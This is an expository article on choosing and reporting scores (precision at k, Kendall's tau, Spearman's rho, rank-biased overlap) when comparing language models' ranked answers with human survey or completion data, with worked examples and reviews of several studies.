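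*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 language models on tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages and on translated English tests. Tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.51 to 0.89, depending on the test. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.51 allows the two top fives to share any number of models, from none to all five, and a tau of 0.89 guarantees only that they share at least one. The paper also reported the overlap of the top fives, which was necessary because tau alone leaves it so uncertain.

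A shorter list can have the same problem if k is small. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a method for ranking the features that most affected a model's decision, such as an applicant's savings or credit history. They ran it twice on the same refused loan, and the two top-three lists shared no features. The data had 16 features, so tau over the whole list could still have been as high as 0.85. That high a tau would not help an applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again.

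### When the scores are likely to diverge

The most extreme disagreements are artificial. A model is unlikely to pick out people's five most common answers and then rank the other 45 in reverse order. Milder disagreements are plausible, and how much they matter depends mainly on the number of candidates.

Tau averages over three groups of pairs: two answers from people's top five, one top-five answer and one lower answer, and two lower answers. P@5 is perfect whenever the model orders every pair in the second group correctly, and the other two groups don't affect it.

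| Candidates | Pairs within the top five | Pairs across the cut | Pairs among the rest | Average tau if only the rest is in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 (36%) | 15 (54%) | 3 (11%) | 0.89 |
| 20 | 10 (5%) | 75 (39%) | 105 (55%) | 0.45 |
| 50 | 10 (1%) | 225 (18%) | 990 (81%) | 0.19 |
| 100 | 10 (0.2%) | 475 (10%) | 4,465 (90%) | 0.10 |

If a model ranks people's top five of fifty candidates perfectly but orders the 45 rarer answers at random, its P@5 is 1 and its tau averages only 0.19. This is probably the most common way for a high P@5 to come with a low tau. The low tau may not reflect a flaw in the model, since the order of people's rare answers is often unreliable.

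*Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of ranking training documents. It uses the overlap of the top documents rather than rho, partly because rho's sensitivity to large differences in rank lets the bottom of the list dominate. Rho itself treats the two ends of a list alike, but the bottom dominates because it is much longer than the top, so its items can change rank by more.

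Errors within the top five, by contrast, lower rank correlation less as the list gets longer. With eight candidates, Model 2's reversed top five lowers tau to 0.286. With fifty candidates and no other mistakes, its tau would be 0.98 and its rho 0.998. Both kinds of score would then be nearly perfect for a model that gets the order of the most common answers backwards.

Yilmaz and colleagues found something close to this in TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. They compared the full ranking of the systems with one from a method that saves work by having assessors judge only the documents that some system ranked first. Tau was 0.733 over all the systems and 0.955 among the ten worst, but −0.378 among the ten best, which is worse than chance. Precision at 10 wouldn't have detected this, because it ignores the order of the ten best.

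Errors across the cut between fifth and sixth place can have the opposite effect, lowering P@5 more than tau. If a model swaps people's fifth and sixth answers, P@5 drops from 1.0 to 0.8, whatever the number of candidates. Tau drops by 0.07 with eight candidates and by less than 0.002 with fifty. Five errors across the cut can bring P@5 to 0 while tau hardly changes, as in the model that puts people's top five in places 6 to 10.

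P@5 also ignores how far an answer falls. A model that moves people's fifth answer to sixth place and one that moves it to fiftieth both score 0.8, though tau would be 0.998 for the first and 0.93 for the second. Zuk and colleagues describe this as the difference between a sharp cutoff and a "smooth" measure of overall agreement. The cutoff is harsh in the morning example, where coffee is in people's top five with six mentions and feeding the pet is left out with four.

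A model can make this kind of mistake systematically. Jacobs and Grobol found a rho of 0.48 between people's rankings of sentence completions and a language model's, but they warn against optimism because the model consistently ranked people's likely answers too low. Such a model may rank common answers just below the top k on many questions, and its rho could still be respectable.

Two long rankings can also have a statistically significant correlation but differ in most of their top items. *Representing Entity Importance in AI Knowledge Systems* (2026) compares a ranking of entities by audience evaluation with a ranking by structural authority. Rho was 0.23 (p < 0.001), but the two rankings shared only one entity in their top tens and 34 in their top hundreds.

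### Equal weight for common and rare answers

The morning example is short enough to show what tau and rho leave out. Each row below shows a model whose ranking matches people's except that two neighbouring answers are swapped.

| Answers that trade places | Difference in people's mentions | P@5 | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shower and breakfast (1st and 2nd) | 15 | 1.0 | 0.929 | 0.976 |
| coffee and pet (5th and 6th) | 2 | 0.8 | 0.929 | 0.976 |
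| goodbyes and praying (7th and 8th) | 2 | 1.0 | 0.929 | 0.976 |

Tau and rho are the same in all three rows. Yet a model that puts breakfast first is wrong about the most common answer, which 40 people gave, while only 25 said breakfast. A model that puts praying ahead of the goodbyes is wrong about the order of an answer one person gave and an answer three people gave, and three more respondents who named praying would have reversed that order. P@5 doesn't solve this problem, because it penalizes only the swap in the middle row, which is no more serious than the one in the bottom row.

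Yilmaz and colleagues make the same complaint using an example with a larger error. They compare two rankings of eight items, one with the first four places scrambled (4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8) and the other with the last four scrambled (1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6). Both rankings have five discordant pairs and a tau of 0.643, but Yilmaz and colleagues lean towards the one with the correct top half, because the top of a ranking matters much more in many areas of search research.

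The counts from the morning example strongly support that preference. In the ranking with the scrambled top, the answers in the five discordant pairs differ by 18 mentions on average, compared with 3 in the other ranking. Yet P@5 is higher for the ranking with the scrambled top. It scores 1.0 because all its errors are inside the first five places, while the ranking with the correct top half scores 0.8 because praying has moved up to fifth.

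Tau ignores both where in the list an error occurs and how important the items are, which Kumar and Vassilvitskii treat separately in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*. The two often go together, but not always. If 30 people had said shower and 29 breakfast, swapping them would be an error at the top of the list but would hardly matter. To account for position, some researchers replace tau and rho with versions that give the top of the list more weight. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) puts several of these into a common form. Most of the weights depend on an answer's place and not on how many people gave it, so they would treat 30 against 29 the same as 40 against 25.

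### When the order matters

Suppose an app shows users five suggestions for a morning routine in random order. P@5 is the right score for the model behind it. Users would never see Model 2's reversed order, but they would notice that Model 3 left out the keys and the coffee. The order of the other answers doesn't matter either, because the app doesn't show them. Zuk and colleagues recommend top-k overlap for cases like this, where someone must choose only k items. Their example is selecting genes for further study.

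Fagin and colleagues object that two top-ten lists would count as "very close" under this kind of comparison even if one were the reverse of the other. This is a serious flaw for search results, because people read them from the top. It doesn't matter for the app unless the designer later decides to put the best suggestion first.

A claim that a model predicts what people say most often is different, because it is about order. Model 2's P@5 of 1.0 doesn't support it, since the model puts coffee first and the shower fifth. Tau and rho are better evidence, and both rightly score Model 3 higher. But they support the claim only when the list is short or the errors are spread evenly along it, since a model with fifty candidates can reverse the top five and still have a tau of 0.98. A study that makes this claim could report precision at 1, or compute tau on only people's five most common answers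 and average it over many questions. Model 2 gets the lowest possible score on both, however many other candidates there are.

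## What happens when the model and the people give different answers?

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho compare two rankings of the same answers. When people and a model answer freely, each list usually contains answers that the other lacks, which leaves both correlations undefined. *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) points out that the same problem arises with search engines that have indexed different parts of the web. Researchers who still want to compare the order must decide how to treat the missing answers, and that decision can change the score a lot.

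Suppose people's five most common answers are A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and a model lists A, B, V, W and X. P@5 is 0.4, because two of the model's five answers are in people's top five. Tau compares how the two lists order each pair of answers, but the model's list gives no order for C and D, and people's top five gives none for V and W. Rho uses every answer's rank in both lists, but C has no rank in the model's list.

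The simplest solution is to calculate tau on the shared answers alone. A and B form one pair, which is in the same order in both lists, so tau is 1. But this ignores every answer the model got wrong. A model that listed B, A, C, D and X would have a P@5 of 0.8, but its tau on the four shared answers would be 0.67, lower than that of the model that found only two.

### Counting pairs across both lists

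Since C isn't in the model's top five, it must rank below all five. Fagin and colleagues use this inference to extend Kendall's method to lists with different items. The example has eight distinct answers, which form 28 pairs.

| Pairs | Number | Order in the two lists | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | same | 0 |
| A or B with any of the other six | 12 | same | 0 |
| one of C, D, E with one of V, W, X | 9 | opposite | 1 each |
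| two of C, D, E, or two of V, W, X | 6 | known in only one list | the penalty |

In the second row, A is above C in people's list, and the model must also rank A above C because it listed A but not C. In the third row, people and the model must rank C and V in opposite orders, because people listed only C and the model listed only V.

The researcher has to choose a penalty only for the last six pairs. Fagin and colleagues call a penalty of 0 optimistic, because it counts a disagreement only when the lists prove one. They call a penalty of one half neutral, because it gives the average result over all the ways of completing the two lists with their missing answers. The total penalty over all pairs is 9 if each of the six gets 0, and 12 if each gets one half. Tau is 1 minus twice the total penalty divided by the number of pairs, so it is 0.36 with the optimistic choice and 0.14 with the neutral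 one. If all six pairs were in opposite orders in the two lists, tau would be −0.07.

All of these figures depend on the assumption that an answer missing from a list ranks below everything on it. That is reasonable if the prompt asked for the most common answers first. It fails if the model stopped early, or if C is missing only because someone put the model's wording of it in another category.

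People's full ranking may give the order of some of the unknown pairs. A survey usually counts more than five answers, so V, W and X may appear further down the ranking. If they are sixth, seventh and eighth, the model has them in the right order, and only the three pairs among C, D and E remain unknown. The neutral tau then rises from 0.14 to 0.25. A researcher who cuts people's list to five before comparing it loses this information.

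### Is a reversed list worse than a completely different one?

Tau over all the distinct answers can be higher for a model that gives none of people's answers than for one that gives all of them in the wrong order. If a model lists people's five answers in reverse order, its tau is −1. If it lists five answers that nobody gave, there are ten distinct answers and 45 pairs, of which 25 are in opposite order and 20 are in unknown order. Its tau is then −0.11 if the penalty for each unknown pair is 0, or −0.56 if the penalty is one half.

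Fagin and colleagues think a reversed list should score about halfway between an identical list and one with nothing in common. They get closer to this by dividing the cost by the largest possible cost for two lists of that length, which gives a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). For lists of five, the largest cost is 25 with a penalty of 0 and 35 with a penalty of one half.

| Model's list | Distance with penalty 0 | Distance with penalty one half |
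|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, V, W, X | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| five answers not in people's list | 1 | 1 |

The 0.36 here is a distance, and it matches the tau of 0.36 only by coincidence. Which of the two middle models is closer to people depends on the penalty. A penalty of 0 is better by the halfway criterion, because the distance for a reversed list then approaches 0.5 as the lists get longer, while with a penalty of one half it approaches a third.

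Another option, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, skips the unknown pairs. In the example, 13 of the remaining 22 pairs agree and 9 disagree, so gamma is 4/22, or 0.18. Gamma needs no penalty, but it gives −1 both to a reversed list and to a list that shares no answers with the people's.

### Making the lists contain the same answers

Researchers who prefer to use an ordinary correlation function instead of counting pairs by hand can add the missing answers to the end of each list, tied for last place. In the example, V, W and X tie at the end of the people's list, and C, D and E tie at the end of the model's. Tau-a is then 0.14, the same as with the neutral penalty, because both methods average over the possible orders of the missing answers. Tau-b is 0.16, and rho is 0.275.

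These scores also depend on answers that appear in neither list. If the candidate set has 50 answers, 42 more tie for last place in both rankings. Tau-a then falls to 0.07, while tau-b rises to 0.37, because the extra answers add many pairs in which both rankings place A or B above an answer in neither list. As more such answers are added, tau-b approaches 0.4, which is the model's P@5. A study that calculates tau-b from short lists over a large vocabulary therefore mostly measures overlap, even though it reports a rank correlation.

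The alternative is to have the model rank only people's answers, for example by comparing the probabilities it gives to A, B, C, D and E. Both lists then have the same items, so tau is well defined. If A and B stay on top, tau is between 0.4 and 1, depending on how the model orders C, D and E. But this leaves out V, W and X, which the model would have given before C. P@5 doesn't capture them either, because it is 1.0 for any model that can choose only from people's top five. This method tests only whether the model can order people's answers once it has them. Adding plausible wrong answers to the candidates makes the test harder, but the model can still make only the mistakes that the researcher thought of.

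### Average overlap

Average overlap takes order into account without ranking the missing answers. It compares the first answer in each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and averages the shares that match. *How Many Topics?* (Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham, 2014) traces it to Fagin and colleagues, who defined the corresponding distance, 1 minus average overlap.

When the reference set at each depth is people's answers down to that depth, average overlap is the mean of P@1, P@2 and so on up to P@k. In the morning example, where Model 2 reverses people's top five and Model 3 replaces the fourth and fifth answers, the calculation to depth 5 is:

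- Model 2: (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.75 + 1) / 5 = 0.42
- Model 3: (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.87

Average overlap therefore puts Model 3 ahead, as tau does, even though average overlap is calculated entirely from precision scores. Model 2 scores 0.42, barely above the average of 0.375 for a random order of the eight candidates. The model that lists A, B, V, W and X scores 0.71, well above Model 2, even though three of its answers are wrong.

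Average overlap gives these results because it weights the top of the lists heavily. An answer that is first in both lists counts at all five depths and contributes 0.46 to the score. An answer that is fifth in either list counts only at the last depth and contributes 0.04. Average overlap would therefore be a poor score for the app that shows its suggestions in random order.

Greene and colleagues use a variant of average overlap that divides the number of shared items at each depth by the number of distinct items in both lists (the Jaccard index) instead of by the depth. They studied topic models, which summarize a collection of texts as lists of typical words. One of their examples compares "album, music, best, award, win" with "sport, best, win, medal, award". The lists share three words, but the first two words of one don't overlap with the first two of the other. The Jaccard version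 gives 0.15 and average overlap gives 0.24, so researchers need to report which they used.

### Rank-biased overlap

Average overlap stops at a chosen depth and gives every depth up to it the same weight. Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced, has no fixed end. It gives each depth slightly less weight than the one before:

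RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + p³A₄ + …)

Here A₁ is the share of answers that match at depth 1, A₂ the share at depth 2, and so on. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. You can think of p as the chance that someone comparing the lists from the top goes on to the next place. On average, this person would look at 5 places if p is 0.8, 10 if p is 0.9 and 20 if p is 0.95.

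The formula assumes infinitely long lists, but real lists are finite. If p is 0.9, the first five depths have weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and 0.066, which add up to 0.41. Two identical lists of five answers score only 0.41 if the calculation stops there, because the other 0.59 of the weight is on depths beyond the end of the lists.

Webber and colleagues solve this by extrapolating. They assume that the agreement at the last visible depth continues forever, so identical lists score 1. They also give lower and upper bounds for the least and most agreement the unseen places could contain. The table below uses only the first five answers in each list, with p at 0.9.

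| | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model listing A, B, V, W, X |
|---|---|---|---|
| P@5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average overlap | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| RBO, truncated | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| RBO, lower bound | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RBO, extrapolated | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| RBO, upper bound | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

With p at 0.9, the value that many studies use, truncated RBO puts Model 3 far ahead of Model 2, but extrapolated RBO puts Model 2 slightly ahead. Extrapolation adds the weight of all the unseen places to that of the agreement at depth 5, which is P@5. P@5 therefore carries more than half of the weight in an extrapolated score for five answers. Lowering p to 0.8 gives extrapolated scores of 0.53 for Model 2 and 0.81 for Model 3, and lowering it to 0.5 gives 0.15 and 0.96. The order of the two models reverses just below 0.9.

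Extrapolation is also wrong for Model 3, because it assumes that agreement stays at 0.6 after depth 5. Agreement actually rises, since the model's list and people's contain the same seven answers by seventh place. Over all eight places, Model 3 scores 0.95 and Model 2 still scores 0.74. Asking for longer lists works better than choosing a cleverer formula, provided that people's rarer answers are common enough to rank.

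Another correction divides the truncated score by the maximum for lists of that length, which is 0.41 here. This gives 0.36 for Model 2 and 0.89 for Model 3. As p approaches 1, this rescaled score approaches average overlap, while the extrapolated score approaches P@5, so "RBO with a high p" can refer to two quite different measures.

Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, describe software that reports the lower bound as the score, together with the upper bound. For Model 3 these would be 0.52 and 0.95, so five answers leave the score very uncertain. They also ask whether each list is a ranking. If a prompt requested five answers in no particular order, the model's list is a set, and RBO would score an order that doesn't matter. For this case, their software includes rank-biased recall, which weights each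 of the model's answers by its place in people's ranking. With the parameter at 0.9, Model 2 scores 0.41 and Model 3 scores 0.38. The gap is small because the keys and the coffee, which Model 3 left out, are only a little higher in people's ranking than the answers it gave instead.

### Ties in rank-biased overlap

Suppose again that coffee and feeding the pet tie for fifth place in people's ranking. Model 2 lists coffee but not feeding the pet, so whether it matches people's top five depends on what the tie means. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) distinguishes three ways to treat ties.

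Webber and colleagues' original version treats tied items as really sharing a place, as two athletes with the same time share second place. People's top five then has six answers, and the agreement with Model 2 at depth 5 is twice the number of shared answers divided by the total length of the two lists, or 10/11 (0.91). Statisticians usually see a tie as uncertainty about which item comes first. On that view, one can either average over the possible orders, which gives 0.90, or correct for the information lost to the tie, which gives 0.95. These options correspond to tau-a and tau-b, and of the two, only the corrected one is certain to give a list with ties a score of 1 against itself.

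A tie in a survey usually reflects uncertainty, because a few more respondents would probably have broken it. If people's ranking is the standard, the average seems the best choice, for the same reason as tau-a. *Assessing top-k preferences* (Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker, 2020) is more generous and compares a search engine's results with whichever order of the tied items suits them best. Model 2 would then score 1 at depth 5. This makes sense when any order of the tied items is equally good, as with search results that all answer the question fully, but less sense when one answer probably is more common and the survey was too small to show it.

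Sorting ties alphabetically is worse than any of these, because it puts tied answers in the same order in both lists, which artificially raises the score. Corsi and Urbano compared scores from the treatments with RBO scores computed after breaking ties arbitrarily. The scores differed by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons for real search results, and in about 70% for simulated rankings where about half of the items were tied. Repeated sampling from a model can easily produce that many ties. In an example from Corsi and Urbano's other paper, truncated RBO for two six-item lists ranges from 0.34 to 0.71 depending on how the ties are broken.

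### Repeated lists and salience scores

Anthropologists have long worked with lists that contain different items. In a free-list interview, people name every member they can think of in a category, such as illnesses or kinds of fish, and the researcher looks for items that many people name early. Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) apply this method to language models in *Reach Into The CHOIR*. They asked nine models for their top 25 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts, repeating each request with different wordings and temperatures. Software then grouped similar responses into concepts.

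They scored each concept with a measure called Smith's S. In a list of L concepts, the one in place R gets (L − R + 1)/L points, so the first gets 1 and the last gets 1/L. A concept that isn't in the list gets 0. Smith's S is the concept's average points over all the lists. If a concept is first in one list, third of five in another and missing from a third, its S is (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or 0.53.

Smith's S combines many partial lists into one ranking, which may contain answers that a single list would miss. But it mixes how often an answer appears with how early it appears. In lists of 25, an answer that is first in half of them and missing from the rest scores 0.50, while one that is always thirteenth scores 0.52. If each person gives only one answer, S is the share of people who gave it. Comparing S from a model's long lists with the shares in a one-answer survey would therefore be misleading.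 It would be fairer to ask people for lists too, as in the survey of American students that Parikh used.

Two groups can still name different things when their answers are ranked by Smith's S, so Wigler and Tsfasman needed RBO to compare the models' rankings. They set p at 0.9 and divided each result by the average RBO after randomly reassigning concepts among the models. On the 24 prompts with the narrowest range of answers, the average RBO between models was 0.24, about 6.5 times the chance level. On the 13 broadest prompts, it was 0.03, barely above chance. Without this baseline, a reader might think that the models disagreed on both kinds of prompt. Wigler and Tsfasman compared the models only with one another, but the same baseline would work for comparing them with people.

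The wording of the request also affected which answers appeared. Wigler and Tsfasman added an instruction to "push beyond your first instincts", and on 65 of the 100 prompts more than half of the resulting concepts were new. A model given that instruction might match people's answers less well only because people had received a different instruction.

### What a study needs to report

In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeatedly asked four AI search services the same questions about products such as sports shoes, and compared the sources cited on consecutive days. The average Jaccard index was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the topic, and RBO was between 0.21 and 0.26. They conclude from the lower RBO that the order of the sources changed as well as the selection.

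The order may well have changed, but the lower RBO doesn't show that it did. Schulte and colleagues used truncated RBO with p = 0.9, which can't exceed 0.41 for lists of five or 0.65 for lists of ten. Two identical lists of five would therefore have a Jaccard index of 1 but an RBO of 0.41. The paper states the value of p and the truncation, so a reader can spot the problem.

The Jaccard index is also easy to misread, because it divides the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources across both lists. If two days' lists are equally long, an index of 0.35 means that about 52% of each day's sources also appear on the other day, so roughly half change. Schulte and colleagues instead take 0.35 to mean that about 65% of the sources change from one day to the next. A P@5 of 0.4, as in the example with A, B, V, W and X, corresponds to a Jaccard index of only 0.25.

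Researchers can make these choices without noticing if they leave software defaults in place. According to TopKLists' *Calculate modified Kendall's tau distance*, a help page for the statistics language R, the penalty for unknown pairs is 0 unless the user changes it. PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, the documentation for a library used in search research, gives a default p of 0.99. With five answers and that p, a truncated score can't exceed 0.05, and 95% of the weight in an extrapolated score comes from unseen places. That default may suit lists of a hundred search results, but it is too high for five survey answers.

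A study that reports tau or rho for free answers should therefore state which answers it included, where it placed the missing ones and which version of tau it used. If it used Fagin and colleagues' method, it should also give the penalty and the scale. If it used RBO, it should give p, the length of the lists, how it treated ties and whether the score is truncated or extrapolated. The number of shared answers is worth reporting in every case. In the example, a tau of 1 would mislead fewer readers if the study added that it was calculated from only two of the five answers.

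## What have studies found that scored models both ways?

Few studies give both a top-of-list score and a rank correlation for the same models. The two scores usually put the models in the same order, and the exceptions are too small to trust. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most of these studies used short lists, on which the two scores can't give very different results, and models that are old or small by 2026 standards.

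### Ties on one score

*Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* (Shen, Hofer and colleagues, 2018) shows what a rank correlation can add. The study used a simplified version of the board game Codenames, in which one player's clue has to lead another to the right words. A "speaker" saw a few nouns, two of which were targets, and chose the adjective most likely to point a partner to those two. When the targets were "heart" and "phone", people strongly preferred "empty". The study had 1,460 people solve 20 puzzles each.

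The study predates today's language models, so it compared people's choices with simpler measures of word association. Bigram counts measure how often an adjective and a noun occur together in books. ConceptNet is a network of common-sense relations between concepts. Word2Vec turns words into vectors learned from news text, and a topic model compares the topics that words tend to appear in.

Shen and colleagues measured how often a method's first choice was also people's most common choice, which is precision at 1. They also calculated Spearman's rho between the method's ranking of all the options and people's ranking. In the first experiment, speakers chose from eight adjectives, so a random ranking would average 0.125 on precision at 1 and 0 on rho.

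| Method | Top answer | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | 0.418 | 0.516 |
| ConceptNet | 0.405 | 0.346 |
| Word2Vec | 0.278 | 0.279 |
| Topic model | 0.089 | 0.055 |

Bigrams and ConceptNet nearly tie on the top answer. If there were 79 puzzles, which fits the figures, bigrams matched people on 33 and ConceptNet on 32. Bigrams score much higher on rank correlation (rho). If the errors are independent, the gap in rho is about three times its standard error, while the gap on the top answer is a sixth of its standard error.

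Since both methods found people's favourite adjective about equally often, the advantage of bigrams must come from the rest of the order. They may have ranked the less popular adjectives better, or placed the favourite higher when they missed it, for example second where ConceptNet put it sixth. Rho can also detect smaller differences because it uses the positions of eight adjectives in each puzzle, while the top-answer score uses only a single hit or miss.

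The second experiment, in which "listeners" received an adjective and chose two of three nouns, showed the same pattern. Bigrams scored 0.561 on the top answer and Word2Vec scored 0.545, a difference of about one puzzle, but their rank correlations (rho) were 0.618 and 0.408.

A later study of stereotypes found a tie, but this result is less informative. In *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022) asked people how American society views 25 social groups, such as veterans and teenagers. Participants rated each group from 0 to 100 on 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as powerless and powerful. After quality checks, each group had 20 sets of ratings.

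The researchers compared the ratings with two early models that fill in missing words, BERT and its successor RoBERTa. They measured how strongly each model associates a trait with a group in four ways:

- **Embedding distance** measures how close the model's internal representations of the group and the trait are.
- **Probability** measures how much naming the group raises the chance that the model fills a gap with the trait.
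- **Corrected probability** does the same but handles trait words that the model splits into several pieces.
- **The sensitivity test** measures how much the model's last layer would have to change for the trait to become its first choice.

| Method | RoBERTa: tau | RoBERTa: precision at 3 | BERT: tau | BERT: precision at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.019 | 0.500 | 0.111 | 0.587 |
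| Probability | 0.169 | 0.620 | 0.094 | 0.533 |
| Corrected probability | 0.175 | 0.653 | 0.015 | 0.560 |
| Sensitivity test | 0.199 | 0.653 | 0.116 | 0.613 |

With RoBERTa, corrected probability and the sensitivity test have the same precision at 3 but different taus. However, the researchers had chosen the wording of their test sentences that gave the highest tau on four of the 25 groups. When they left those four groups out, the taus were nearly equal too, at 0.173 and 0.174.

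### What precision at 3 measured

The stereotype study's precision score is easier to do well on than the usual kind, because the model's top three don't have to be among people's top three. For each group, Cao and colleagues took the three trait pairs on which the model leaned furthest towards one side, such as "powerful" over "powerless", and counted each as correct if people's average rating was on the same side of 50. They did the same for the three pairs on which the model leaned furthest the other way, and averaged the two results.

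Precision at k ignores how strongly people associate a trait with a group. White participants rated men 84.8 for dominant, 81.4 for powerful and 78.3 for confident, but only 56.1 for science-oriented, 53.3 for modern and 50.9 for trustworthy. Judged against these ratings, a model that picked the last three traits would score as well as one that picked the first three.

Random picks also score high. Suppose people put a group above 50 on 12 of the 16 pairs. Pairs picked at random for the high end would be right 75% of the time, and those picked for the low end 25% of the time, which averages to 50%. Any other split gives the same average. Cao and colleagues write that about two of the model's three strongest associations agree with people. That is true of the best methods, but random picks would average one and a half out of three.

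Once a model has all six traits on the correct side, its precision is the same whether it orders them well or badly. With the sensitivity test, RoBERTa had perfect precision for both elderly people and Asian people, but its tau was 0.700 for elderly people and 0.243 for Asian people.

### Reversals

The two kinds of score conflict most directly in the BERT results. Correcting the probabilities lowers tau from 0.094 to 0.015 but raises precision at 3 from 0.533 to 0.560, so whether the correction appears to help depends on which score a researcher uses.

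The precision gap is too small to support that choice. Each score comes from 150 checks, six traits for each of 25 groups, so 0.533 means 80 correct and 0.560 means 84. Even if the checks were independent, each score would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the gap.

The gap in tau is larger, and it remains when the four groups used to choose the wording are left out. The taus are then 0.071 and −0.007, but neither is significantly different from zero. The correction may make BERT's order slightly less like people's, and there is no good evidence that it improves the traits at the ends of the list.

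Larger differences in the same table appear in both scores. RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on both tau and precision with three of the four methods, and lower on both with embedding distance.

The word game's second experiment, in which speakers chose among four adjectives, also had a reversal. ConceptNet scored higher than Word2Vec on the top answer (0.564 against 0.491) but lower on rho (0.170 against 0.200). Each gap is smaller than the standard error of either method's score, and the paper's supplement lists 0.481 for both methods on the top answer.

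The supplement also differs from the main text on speakers in the first experiment, where it gives bigrams 0.380 on the top answer and 0.474 on rho. Those figures would turn the near-tie with ConceptNet into a reversal, in which ConceptNet leads on the top answer and bigrams lead on rho. Shen and colleagues say that bigrams came first in nine of twelve comparisons, which matches the supplement, but the main tables show ten. In both versions, bigrams lead by a wide margin on rho, while the gap on the top answer is only one or two puzzles.

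The supplement also appears to swap the listeners' and speakers' rhos for the second experiment. The main text's values are more plausible, because the supplement's would give bigrams by far the best rho among speakers despite one of the worst top-answer scores.

A newer example comes from the study of students' wrong answers. Besides the rank correlations, Liu and colleagues looked at the questions each model got wrong and counted how often it chose the students' most common wrong answer. When the models chose among lettered options, the results were:

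| Model | Rho | Tau | Errors that match students' most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 0.348 | 0.319 | 58.6% of 561 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.332 | 0.302 | 59.3% of 435 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.331 | 0.301 | 56.5% of 794 |
| Llama-70B | 0.277 | 0.269 | 54.2% of 747 |
| Llama-8B | 0.269 | 0.240 | 51.4% of 1,259 |

The two scores rank the two best models differently. Qwen-14B has the higher correlations, while Qwen-72B more often makes the students' most common mistake. But Qwen-72B's lead there is 0.7 percentage points, or about three of its 435 errors. The two percentages also come from different sets of questions, because the models didn't get the same ones wrong. A third score, which gives partial credit for choosing a less common mistake, puts Qwen-14B ahead again.

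With only three options, a top-answer score and tau can conflict only slightly on a question. If a model ranks the students' most common mistake first, at most one of the three pairs can be discordant, so tau is 1 or 0.33. If it ranks another option first, at least one pair is discordant, so tau is at most 0.33.

If the rest of the order is random, the average tau equals the share of top-answer matches minus one third. Qwen-14B's 58.6% would therefore give a tau of 0.25, compared with its actual 0.319. The comparison is rough because the actual tau covers all 3,202 questions, while the percentage covers only the model's errors, but it suggests that much of the correlation comes from the top answer.

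The way the researchers presented the options made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. Measuring the probability of each option's full text, instead of having the models pick a letter, lowered Qwen-72B's rho from 0.332 to 0.170 and its share of matching errors from 59.3% to 42.6%. Both scores fell for all five models in the table.

### Answers in people's own words

In all three of these studies, people chose from options or moved a slider. Sentence completion is closer to an open-ended survey, because people can write any word they like. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, used 3,085 sentences with at least 100 human responses each. For the sentence about the man who hated bees, the top five completions are:

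| Place | People | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hive | swarm | bee |
| 2 | swarm | bee | swarm |
| 3 | bee | hive | hive |
| 4 | nest | sting | black |
| 5 | wasp | spider | bad |

RoBERTa and GPT-2 both have a P@5 of 0.6, with the same three correct words. Tau on those three words is −0.33 for RoBERTa and −1 for GPT-2, which ranks them in exactly the reverse of people's order. Three words are far too few to show that RoBERTa orders answers better, but the example shows that models with the same precision score can order real completions differently.

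GPT-2's last two words also suggest a problem with the comparison. People were finishing the sentence, whereas GPT-2 was predicting the next word, which could be an adjective before a noun. Words like "black", which make poor endings, take up places in the model's top five and lower its precision. These words don't affect the study's rho, because Jacobs and colleagues calculated it only over words that people gave. They acknowledge that this may make the correlation look too good.

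Neither kind of score was high over the whole collection. Pythia-160M, a small model, ranked people's most common answer first 28% of the time. Its 40 most likely words generally included no more than ten of people's answers. Larger Pythia models, tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, had higher correlations, but rho stayed below 0.5.

Two studies from 2026 used the same sentences and got similar correlations. Jacobs and Grobol reported a rho of 0.48 for a version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. They also compared a model with simpler predictors. The model's rho with people was 0.375, compared with 0.177 for counts of five-word sequences and 0.007 for overall word frequency. A preference for common words therefore can't explain the model's agreement with people.

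Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three small models in *surprisal is Not a Theory*. Pythia-160M had the highest rho, at 0.452. Agreement was weaker for answers that few people gave, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of responses. The final predictions of Pythia-160M and GPT-2 were much closer to each other than to people's, with an ordinary correlation of 0.92 between the two models and 0.425 between Pythia-160M and people.

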